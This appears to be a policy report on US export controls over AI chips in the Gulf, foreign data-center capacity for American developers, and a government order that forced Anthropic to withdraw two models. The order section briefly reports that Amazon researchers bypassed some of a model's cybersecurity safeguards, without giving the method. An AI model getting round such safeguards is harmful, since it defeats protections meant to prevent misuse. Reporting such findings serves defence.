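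Democratic lawmakers said before the November 2026 midterm elections that they would investigate if they won control of Congress. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that a complete reversal was hard to imagine even if they did, because American cloud companies and the Gulf now depend on each other.

Other critics are more concerned about security. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative research organization, told the Wall Street Journal that being a good partner against Iran doesn't prove that the UAE can keep a data center secure.

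### What the conditions are for

The conditions on Gulf chips serve different purposes, and most of them fall on the host country or its companies.

| Purpose | Conditions | Who has to meet them |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Physical security and cybersecurity, customer checks, reporting, no diversion, no Huawei equipment | G42, Humain, Microsoft and the two Gulf governments |
| Investment | American data centers at least as large as those in the UAE | The UAE |
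| Ownership | Become a US company by April 6, 2027, or apply again | G42 and Core42 |
| Foreign policy | No formal condition, but BIS cited military cooperation as a reason for better treatment | The UAE |
| AI safety | None published on training or testing models | |

Security conditions appear at every stage, but their legal force may have weakened. The July rule ended the license requirement for G42, which may have released the company from some duties in its November 2025 license, unless another agreement preserves them. Morgan Lewis expects the security systems that Emirati companies built under their earlier licenses to influence what the US government asks of others in the region.

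The investment condition has lasted too. *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring on Mondaq, says the July approvals depend on the UAE's renewed promise of matching investment. BIS didn't write that promise into the list, so American companies don't have to prove that the UAE has kept it before they import chips.

The "responsible AI" part of Microsoft's contract with G42 is the closest thing to an AI safety condition. No published condition requires a developer to test a model, accept outside inspectors or limit what it trains in the Gulf. The Diffusion Rule would have restricted the training of the largest closed models there, but BIS never enforced it. Unpublished license terms could include more, though officials have described them only as security and reporting requirements.

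BIS could have attached safety conditions to individual licenses for OpenAI or xAI in the UAE. The companies haven't needed those licenses since July, so the government would now have to amend the list or impose the conditions some other way.

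## How much computing capacity the Gulf, Europe and Asia offer American developers

OpenAI no longer needs a license to send chips to Abu Dhabi, but its large site there had no computing capacity in operation in late November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026). Export rules determine where a developer may put its next cluster, but how soon it can build there depends on buildings, electricity and the host government.

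### Sites abroad that American developers use or have planned

The industry measures data centers by electric power. IT power is the power available to the computing hardware. Epoch AI estimates that a site's total power is 20% to 50% higher because of cooling and other equipment.

The table lists large sites outside the United States that a leading American developer uses or has planned to use, plus one in Malaysia whose customers are unknown. The figures for running capacity are Epoch AI's estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. The figures for announced capacity are rougher because companies don't always say which kind of power they mean.

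| Site | Developer | Announced (MW) | Running (MW) | Owner of the chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | OpenAI | 1,000, in a planned campus of 5,000 | 0 (November 2026) | Probably G42 | Under construction, first 200 MW due December 2026 |
| Narvik, Norway | Microsoft, with OpenAI as its customer | 230 | 0 (August 2026) | Probably Nscale | Under construction, 92 MW due by the end of 2026 |
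| Øvrebø, Norway | Possibly OpenAI | 42 | 42 (August 2026) | CoreWeave | Running |
| Stargate UK | OpenAI | No figure | None reported | Not announced | On hold |
| Saudi Arabia, with Humain | xAI | 500 | None reported | Not announced | Planned since November 2025 |
| Southern Norway | Google | 240 | None reported | Google | Under construction, for cloud storage |
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | Unknown | 473 | 473 (October 2026) | Unknown | Running |

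Anthropic and Meta have no site in the table. Both have put their largest known clusters in the United States.

OpenAI has changed its plans for two of the European sites. EnergyTech's *230-MW Stargate Norway AI Project Unites OpenAI, NVIDIA and Hydropower* described Narvik in 2025 as OpenAI's first data center project in Europe. OpenAI later put its British project on hold. A week after that, the British cloud company Nscale said that Microsoft would rent capacity in Narvik originally meant for OpenAI, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* OpenAI may still use the site indirectly, as Perrigo (2026) reported in June in *Inside the AI Boom's Arctic Outpost* that Nscale was building it for Microsoft and Microsoft's customer OpenAI.

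Several Asian plans are too early-stage to include in the table. Google announced in October 2025 that it would build a gigawatt-scale AI hub in Visakhapatnam, India. That month, OpenAI signed agreements with Samsung and SK to explore data centers in South Korea. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to take an initial 100 megawatts from India's Tata group, with room to grow to a gigawatt.

### The largest American sites

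Epoch AI's database contains 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The five largest are all in the United States, as are the five that will be largest once completed, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

| Site | Developer | Running, November 2026 (MW) | Planned (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | xAI | 1,246 | 1,531 by 2027 |
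| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 | 1,925 by 2028 |
| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 | Outside the top five |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | Outside the top five |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | Outside the top five |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | Outside the top five | 2,263 by 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | Outside the top five | 1,750 by 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Outside the top five | 1,632 by 2028 |

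About one in five of these estimates will be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, but the difference in scale is clear. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 rose by 300 megawatts in November, more than the entire first stage of Stargate UAE. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, reported that month that the regional utility had connected the site to the grid. Elon Musk said the connection would add almost a gigawatt, but the utility did not confirm that figure.

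OpenAI also plans to build most of its capacity in the United States. By May 2026 its Stargate program with Oracle and SoftBank had reached about seven gigawatts of planned capacity toward a target of ten, according to Quartz (2026). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects that the New Mexico site alone would hold the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s in late 2028, about two and a half times what Epoch AI projects for the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE.

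### The share abroad, announced and running

The share of American developers' computing capacity that is abroad depends heavily on whether one counts planned capacity or only working machines. The total for working machines below includes only Øvrebø, where OpenAI is a possible user. The announced total adds Stargate UAE's first gigawatt, Narvik and the Saudi plan, but leaves out the British project and Google's storage site.

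The calculation uses two comparisons because neither is exact. Comparing the foreign sites with only the five largest American ones makes the foreign share too high, because it leaves out dozens of smaller American sites. Dividing by the capacity of every site in Epoch AI's database makes the share slightly too low, because some of those sites have nothing to do with American developers. For planned capacity, the calculation starts with a September copy of the database, published by Globaia (2026), whose 86 sites would reach 35.7 gigawatts when complete. It then adds the announced plans missing from that copy.

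| What counts as abroad | Megawatts abroad | Share, beside the five largest US sites | Share of all tracked sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 42 | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Running, if Americans used all of Nusajaya | 515 | 10% | 3% |
| Announced | 1,772 | 16% | 5% |
| Announced, with the whole 5-gigawatt UAE campus | 5,772 | 39% | 14% |

The announced share is more than 15 times the running share in every comparison. Adding two gigawatts for Google's and OpenAI's plans in India would raise the announced share from 16% to 29%, but would not change the capacity running today.

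Much of the gap is due to timing. Stargate UAE and Narvik should both start running around the end of 2026, which would raise operating capacity from 42 megawatts to about 330. American sites also have less capacity built than announced, but they are much further along. New Carlisle already runs more than half its planned capacity and Colossus 2 about four-fifths.

The rest of the gap comes from projects that may never reach their announced size. xAI's Saudi site still needs chip licenses, and four of the five gigawatts in Abu Dhabi are still only planned. Companies and governments also have reason to announce large foreign projects early, because doing so can help them win permits, investment and diplomatic favor.

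These shares probably understate what American companies run abroad. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) estimates that the database, which concentrates on big sites, covered 44% of the world's AI computing capacity in September. Cloud companies operate smaller installations in many countries, such as Microsoft's licensed chips in the UAE, which would draw perhaps 25 megawatts. DC Byte's *Market Spotlight SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025) records the opening of Microsoft's first data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

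Estimates of where computing capacity is located suggest an upper limit on the share of American developers' computing that is abroad. *Compute Power by Geography*, which the small site Visuals for Humans calculated from Epoch AI's older list of computing clusters, put 77.6% of the world's capacity in the United States and 10.8% in China. That left under 12% for all other countries combined, including clusters with no American users. The list only runs to 2025 and may miss many private sites, but the error would have to be large for a quarter of American developers' computing to be abroad.

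### How far Stargate UAE has got

Workers began clearing land for the first two buildings in June 2025. Epoch AI's latest published satellite image, from November 16 of that year, shows both partly built and no clear sign of others under construction.

Later evidence comes mainly from people with a stake in the project. The contractor ALEC said in February 2026 that the structures were up (Zawya, *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*). The UAE's ambassador to Washington said in May that the first chips had reached the country (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). In August an executive at Khazna, the G42 company that builds the data centers, said the company would hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026).

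Epoch AI's projection of 200 megawatts in December 2026 fits those statements, but it is based partly on a comparison with a similar Khazna building in Ajman, which is running more than a year late. Khazna is delivering the 100-megawatt Ajman project in stages of 20 megawatts and has handed over one of them, according to a November report by the Gulf's data center association, summarized in Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط*. If Khazna delivers the Abu Dhabi buildings the same way, OpenAI could start using Stargate UAE in December with much less than 200 megawatts.

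The association's report gives a target of adding 250 megawatts every quarter after the first stage. At that pace the first gigawatt would be ready in late 2027, close to Epoch AI's estimate of January 2028, and the full five gigawatts would take about five years. The target looks optimistic, because the first 200 megawatts took about 18 months to build.

Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE. If so, the lapse of G42's approval in April 2027 could affect the site, because four-fifths of its capacity is due after that date.

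The estimated cost of Stargate UAE has also risen. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, gave an estimate 50% above the original and applied it to the full five-gigawatt campus. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone, which is more plausible because Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion for one gigawatt.

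### Power, money and war in the Gulf

The Gulf's appeal rests on how quickly it can supply electricity. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that the UAE used about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, including about 3 in data centers. It also reports that, at full load, Stargate UAE's first gigawatt would use nearly 9 terawatt-hours a year, and the whole campus would use about a quarter of what the country uses now.

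The UAE therefore has to build most of this supply. Two state-linked companies have financed a $6.1 billion project that combines solar panels and batteries to deliver a steady gigawatt from 2027. Two others are building a one-gigawatt gas plant at Al Dhafra specifically for data centers. Because state-backed bodies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together, a data center in the UAE doesn't have to wait in line with competing projects. In the United States, projects totaling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for a grid connection, though developers will never build many of them.

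Electricity prices matter less to developers than how soon they can get power. Al Bayan gives a rate of about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour for data centers in Abu Dhabi. At that rate, a gigawatt of computing would use about $600 million of electricity a year, before cooling, which is under 2% of what Epoch AI expects the site to cost to build. A difference of a few cents per kilowatt-hour would rarely decide where a developer builds, but a two-year wait for a connection could.

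The Gulf is still a small market. Its six countries had about 1,056 megawatts of data center capacity of every kind running in 2026, less than Colossus 2 has. The UAE had 476 megawatts of that.

The war with Iran has made the Gulf a riskier place to put $30 billion of hardware. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran also attacked. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard warned that AI facilities across the region could become targets if fighting resumed.

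Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September that the UAE was reconsidering the five-gigawatt campus. Four of them said it would probably become a network of sites around the country. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* lists possible defenses from the Reuters report, including missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power. Officials are also considering putting the most sensitive facilities underground or inside mountains. G42 said work was going as planned, and construction of the first phase has continued.

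Spreading capacity across more sites would make each one a less valuable target, but every additional site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling, so the Gulf would lose part of its advantage in speed. Khazna says all its existing data centers kept running through the fighting. That is encouraging for smaller sites but is little evidence of how a campus that Iran has singled out would fare.

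### Power prices and local politics in Europe

American companies need no destination license for Norway, Britain or the European Union, and the region is far from the missile threat in the Gulf. But Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project that advocates building more there. The forecast expects large data centers to take several years to build even in good conditions.

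Northern Norway has some of Europe's cheapest power. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) puts local hydropower at 4 to 5 cents per unit, against up to 10 cents elsewhere in Europe. Site preparation at Narvik began by July 2023, construction of the first building began in August 2025, and Epoch AI expects 92 megawatts to be running by the end of 2026. Microsoft has ordered more than 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips for 2027, according to Converge Digest.

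Narvik, in Norway, will probably provide more computing capacity per megawatt than Stargate UAE. Epoch AI projects about 265,000 H100-equivalents from Narvik's 92 megawatts and 253,000 from the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi, presumably because it assumes Narvik will have newer, more efficient chips. Comparing sites by megawatts alone therefore understates the capacity of recently equipped ones.

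Norway has plentiful hydropower, but AlgorithmWatch's *Despite plenty of renewable energy, data centers split Norwegian society* describes a dispute there over whether new data centers will raise household bills. In the south, a kilowatt-hour costs about ten euro cents, about a third of what German households pay, but Norwegians compare it with the prices they are used to. Other countries have run short of grid capacity. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped taking new data center applications around Dublin in 2022.

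OpenAI's retreat in Britain and Norway is evidence that European projects are among the easier ones to drop. Microsoft's quick move into Narvik suggests that the site was attractive, and that OpenAI pulled back more because of its own priorities or finances than because of problems in Norway.

### Space and power in Asia

Malaysia has the most impressive building record outside the United States. At Nusajaya, the Singapore-based company DayOne expanded its capacity from 50 megawatts at the end of 2024 to 473 in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026). That is about 584,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the first stage of Stargate UAE. A bank consortium recently lent DayOne another $3.67 billion for Johor, according to Baxtel's *Malaysia Data Center Market*.

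Nobody outside the business knows who owns or uses the chips at Nusajaya. *Malaysia's Data Center Boom* lists both Microsoft and the Chinese company ByteDance among the companies spending billions in Johor, so the site can't safely be counted toward American capacity. But it might become available. If Chinese customers in Johor lose access to chips under the November rule, landlords there will have finished buildings with power connections to rent, and American companies can fill them without a license.

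Johor grew partly because Singapore had little room for more data centers. Singapore restricts new ones and allocates capacity through competitive rounds, judging applications on sustainability and economic value. DC Byte recorded four winners in one round and expected another round in late 2025. A company that wants hundreds of megawatts near Singapore's cable links therefore usually builds in Johor.

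Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship advanced American AI chips, so an American developer that wanted to move its servers out of Johor could need Malaysian permission as well as an American license. In October 2026, Malaysia's deputy prime minister told parliament that data centers would also have to get at least 30% of their power from renewable sources.

### What host governments ask in return

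The UAE wants to use the computing capacity as well as host it. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said Stargate UAE will be able to connect all the country's government agencies and commercial institutions to advanced AI models. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI, G42 and the state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership to use AI in oil production, logistics and business decisions, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). At about the same time, Abu Dhabi investment bodies signed agreements with OpenAI covering financial analysis and public administration.

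If the Emirati company G42 and the UAE government take a fifth of the computing, as the 2025 draft framework would have allowed, American companies would get about 800 megawatts of the site's first gigawatt.

The UAE may also ask for more control over security. Its head of cybersecurity said in November that data centers must be secured as "sovereign assets" and that protection has to reach every vendor with remote access, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). He was describing an aim, not a regulation, but such a rule would directly affect OpenAI because its engineers would run models in Abu Dhabi from California.

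Some host-country rules that weren't written for AI companies still hinder them. The UAE doesn't let companies buy power directly from a generator under a long-term contract, so Microsoft or Google would struggle to meet their clean-energy commitments there. Singapore asks data center applicants to show economic benefits and efficient use of power, and Malaysia asks for renewable electricity.

Most of these terms concern energy, local investment and control over data, and few concern how models are trained or tested. A developer that built abroad to avoid American conditions on training or testing would still have to accept other conditions from a government that controls its land, power and permits.

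### Training and everyday use

Foreign sites are better suited to answering users' questions than to the largest training runs. During training, the chips must exchange results after each step, and the next step can't start until the slowest exchange finishes. Distance adds delay, so developers prefer to keep the chips close together. Answering one user's question takes only a few linked chips, so a company can spread millions of users over many sites.

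For the same reason, the UAE's plan to spread its campus across multiple sites would be only a small disadvantage for OpenAI if OpenAI used the sites to serve customers. The ambassador has said that Abu Dhabi could serve about half the world's population. OpenAI used about half its computing for inference in 2025, so serving customers is a large use.

The foreign sites are large enough to train a powerful model. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about five days at full speed. Øvrebø, which has 51,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* (2026), would need a little over three weeks. Real training runs take longer, but both sites could pass the threshold within months.

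Developers compete at a much larger scale than that threshold, however. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s. If the trend continues, the largest site in January 2028 will have more than 5 million, compared with about 2 million at Stargate UAE's completed first phase. A developer that could train only in Abu Dhabi would fall well behind a competitor with a flagship site in the United States.

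### Replacing American capacity or adding to it

A developer that wanted to leave the United States could keep its existing machines where they are and send new purchases abroad. A power plant for data centers is under construction in the UAE, and a site in Malaysia has grown by more than 400 megawatts in under two years. Stargate UAE, Narvik and Nusajaya would together have about 1.7 gigawatts of capacity, more than is planned for Colossus 2.

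American sites also have problems. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has a project, has banned future data centers, and residents near OpenAI's Michigan site oppose that project, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI also pulled out of an expansion at Abilene. In Memphis, environmental groups filed a federal lawsuit over the gas turbines that power xAI's data centers. If local opposition and grid delays get worse, foreign governments that offer land and power together will look more attractive to developers.

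So far, though, American developers have found ways around these problems at home. xAI's owner, SpaceX, turned an empty 444-acre plot near Starbase, Texas, into a site with several large buildings in 83 days, according to *83 дня вместо нескольких лет* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The computers may not have been running by then. The company plans a gas plant of about 750 megawatts there and will not connect it to the public grid. Mississippi regulators upheld the permit for 41 turbines near Memphis, with a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts.

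The contracts also suggest that foreign sites will add to American capacity rather than replace it. If the UAE keeps its promise of matching investment, its campus will lead to new capacity in the United States too. The five largest American sites under development would together reach 9.1 gigawatts, and none of their developers has said it would cancel one in favor of a foreign site. OpenAI instead shelved one project in Europe and gave up its direct claim on another, while its American sites went ahead.

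Until about 2028, the foreign sites mostly supplement American developers' capacity at home. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2027, a fully built first phase in Abu Dhabi would supply about 8% of it, enough for a useful regional base.

The balance could change after that if builders start more sites abroad soon. A developer that decided in early 2027 to move abroad would probably wait 18 months for its first few hundred megawatts in the Gulf, and longer in Europe, unless it rented space that someone else had already built. One early sign of change would be new buildings in satellite images of Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's January 2028 date for the full gigawatt assumes eight more 100-megawatt buildings, none of which appeared in its last image.

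## US controls that follow the company and its models rather than its data centers

An American developer that built its next clusters in Abu Dhabi or Norway would avoid American waits for grid connections, local permits and lawsuits from neighbors. But because it would still be an American company, the US government could restrict what it does with its models as well as its chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, and the order did not depend on where Anthropic's servers were.

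### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also sells access to its models. Soon after Fable's release, Amazon researchers found a way to bypass some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on June 11 during a call with White House officials about another subject, and that they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials,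 according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m., according to a person at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, in any country, and it faced civil and criminal penalties if it didn't comply.

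The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed online.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

David Sacks, by then an informal adviser to the administration, gave the government's account on X, writing that a trusted partner had shown officials a serious weakness, that they had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. Sacks presented the export order as a reluctant last resort. An unnamed source told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

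Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, did that evaluation. Anthropic had written on June 30 that CAISI's researchers considered both the original and the revised safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a gap that worries officials, but the government hasn't published its evaluation.

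Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic before Fable came out. The Washington Post reported that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for an earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company soon after the government asked. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

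In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the weakness narrow and wrote that other public models could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable do. It argued that requiring every company to withdraw models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments." It also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

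Some outside experts agreed that the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. Anthropic had given her the report and had run the comparisons with other models itself, so neither her assessment nor those comparisons are fully independent. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers also objected that the order was hampering defensive work (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

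### What Anthropic changed

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos to organizations on an approved list and their foreign employees, as well as to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained fully restricted until June 30, when he lifted the license requirement for both models. It returned to public use the next day.

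Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. The company said the filter blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It sent blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It would give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before release.
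- It would notify officials quickly of serious weaknesses and patterns of misuse.
- It would assign staff and computing capacity to joint security research.
- It would work toward a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

In his June 30 letter, Lutnick relied on such commitments, according to Baran, and reserved the right to restore the license requirement if Anthropic broke them. Within 18 days, the order on the models had led to testing commitments that no published condition on Gulf chips requires of a developer.

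Other developers were affected too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through a government preview before their wider release in July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, and OpenAI complained that such reviews weren't sustainable.

### Deemed exports and the legal basis for the order

Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, showing a controlled chip design to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco is legally an export to Canada. Lawful permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons.

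Lutnick applied this rule to access to a running AI model. His letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, confirmed early reports that it was an "is informed" letter, the same kind of private notice that BIS had used to restrict Nvidia's H20. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has often used these letters to control semiconductor exports to particular customers in China, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order could also affect Anthropic's business customers if their foreign employees or contractors used the models through internal software.

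The letter rested on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a BIS regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for concern that exports could help these services, but it knows of no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreign person.

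Another dispute is whether someone who uses a model receives any technology. The answer depends on what the government treats as the export.

| What counts as the export | Whom the control reaches | Strength of the legal case |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle the weights, and any foreign site that stores them | Strongest, because the weights are the technology itself |
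| Use of the running model | Every foreign user | Weak, because users never see the weights or the source code |
| Individual answers | Foreign users who receive information needed to make or use a controlled item | Plausible, but Lutnick's order covered whole models and named no such items |

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the fullest case against the middle theory. BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology isn't a release. The EAR also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Commerce could reply that foreign companies copy American models by asking them huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this.

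BIS's earlier advice that remote computing was not an export also counts against the order. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported. The vote suggests that many members thought the agency lacked the power to control remote access. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the legal framework "at least facially plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written a day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground."

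The department's decision process also drew criticism. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technology. Kessler testified that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the interagency process used for licenses.

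No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A developer that received a similar letter would have to comply first and litigate afterward, as Anthropic's customers did, with no precedent to rely on.

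Moving servers abroad could strengthen the government's legal case, because a developer with all its servers in Texas can at least argue that it has never exported anything. To run Fable in Abu Dhabi, Anthropic would have to send the weights there, which is an export even without the deemed export rule. American-origin items also remain subject to the EAR wherever they go, so giving a foreign user the weights from a server in the UAE could be a reexport or a transfer.

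### The control on model weights and its repeal

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a standing license requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, under a new classification, ECCN 4E091. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, explains that the control excluded open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The rule would also have required strict security wherever companies stored the most advanced American weights abroad.

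BIS paired this classification with a foreign direct product rule for weights, like the one for chips. Without that rule, a company could train a model in another country and argue that the weights were not of US origin. BIS never enforced either measure, and the November 2026 rule removed both, as Holland & Knight confirms. No published rule now requires a license just because a developer sends a frontier model's weights to its own data center in Norway.

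The repeal may have made the place of training matter more. An "is informed" letter of the kind Lutnick used can cover only items subject to the EAR. A model trained in California clearly has an American origin. If American engineers trained one remotely on a cluster in Abu Dhabi, BIS could argue that the weights embody American technology, but it could no longer rely on the special rule for foreign-made weights. Nobody has tested whether a letter could cover such weights, and a developer whose executives all live in San Francisco would take a large risk by ignoring one.

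BIS can still control models by sending more letters or by publishing a control under 0Y521, a temporary classification for items not yet on its main list. Mayer Brown suggests 0Y521 as a fairer approach because every developer could see the criteria. BIS's end-use controls also still apply to exports that would help foreign weapons programs or military intelligence. BIS is less likely to return to its old view in the next dispute over a model because it claimed authority over remote access to chips in the November rule.

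President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary alternative, under which developers may give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose early users. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) pointed out that the order disclaimed any intention of licensing AI models, yet Lutnick imposed a license requirement on Anthropic ten days later. In July, a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler answered that developers had now seen that BIS can restrict a model's distribution if they ignore the voluntary process, according to S&P Global.

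### Contracts, investors and laws that apply wherever the servers are

Washington can also pressure a developer through its customers. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Defense Department labeled the company a "supply-chain risk," which barred defense contractors from using its models on Pentagon contracts, and the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using them. Anthropic is challenging the label in court. Servers in Norway wouldn't have protected Anthropic, because the government was deciding what it and its contractors would buy.

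Investors also tie Anthropic to the United States. The company was valued at $965 billion in May 2026 and had filed to list its shares there. Bove (2026) argued in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could obstruct the listing, as could the risk that officials might switch off the company's models again. Amazon's position is even more awkward because it invests in Anthropic, supplies its computing capacity, and was the source of the complaint that led to the order.

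State laws on frontier developers also apply to the company. The computing threshold in California's SB 53 doesn't depend on where the chips were. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, would have these duties even for a model they trained entirely in the Gulf. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

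The EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based or trains the model. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can avoid these duties by keeping its model off the EU market.

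### What moving the headquarters would cost

To loosen its legal ties to the United States, a developer would have to move the company itself, and its existing models would be the first obstacle. Sending their weights to a new headquarters in London would be an export, and the Commerce Department could require a license by letter before the files left. The company could avoid this requirement only by training new models abroad without relying on controlled American technology, and it would still need American chips.

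The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews deals that would give a foreign buyer control of an American business, and the president can block them. A reorganization that merely placed a British holding company above the same American shareholders might avoid review, because the committee's rules generally don't treat a company as foreign if US nationals own most of it. Large foreign shareholders would weaken the case for avoiding review.

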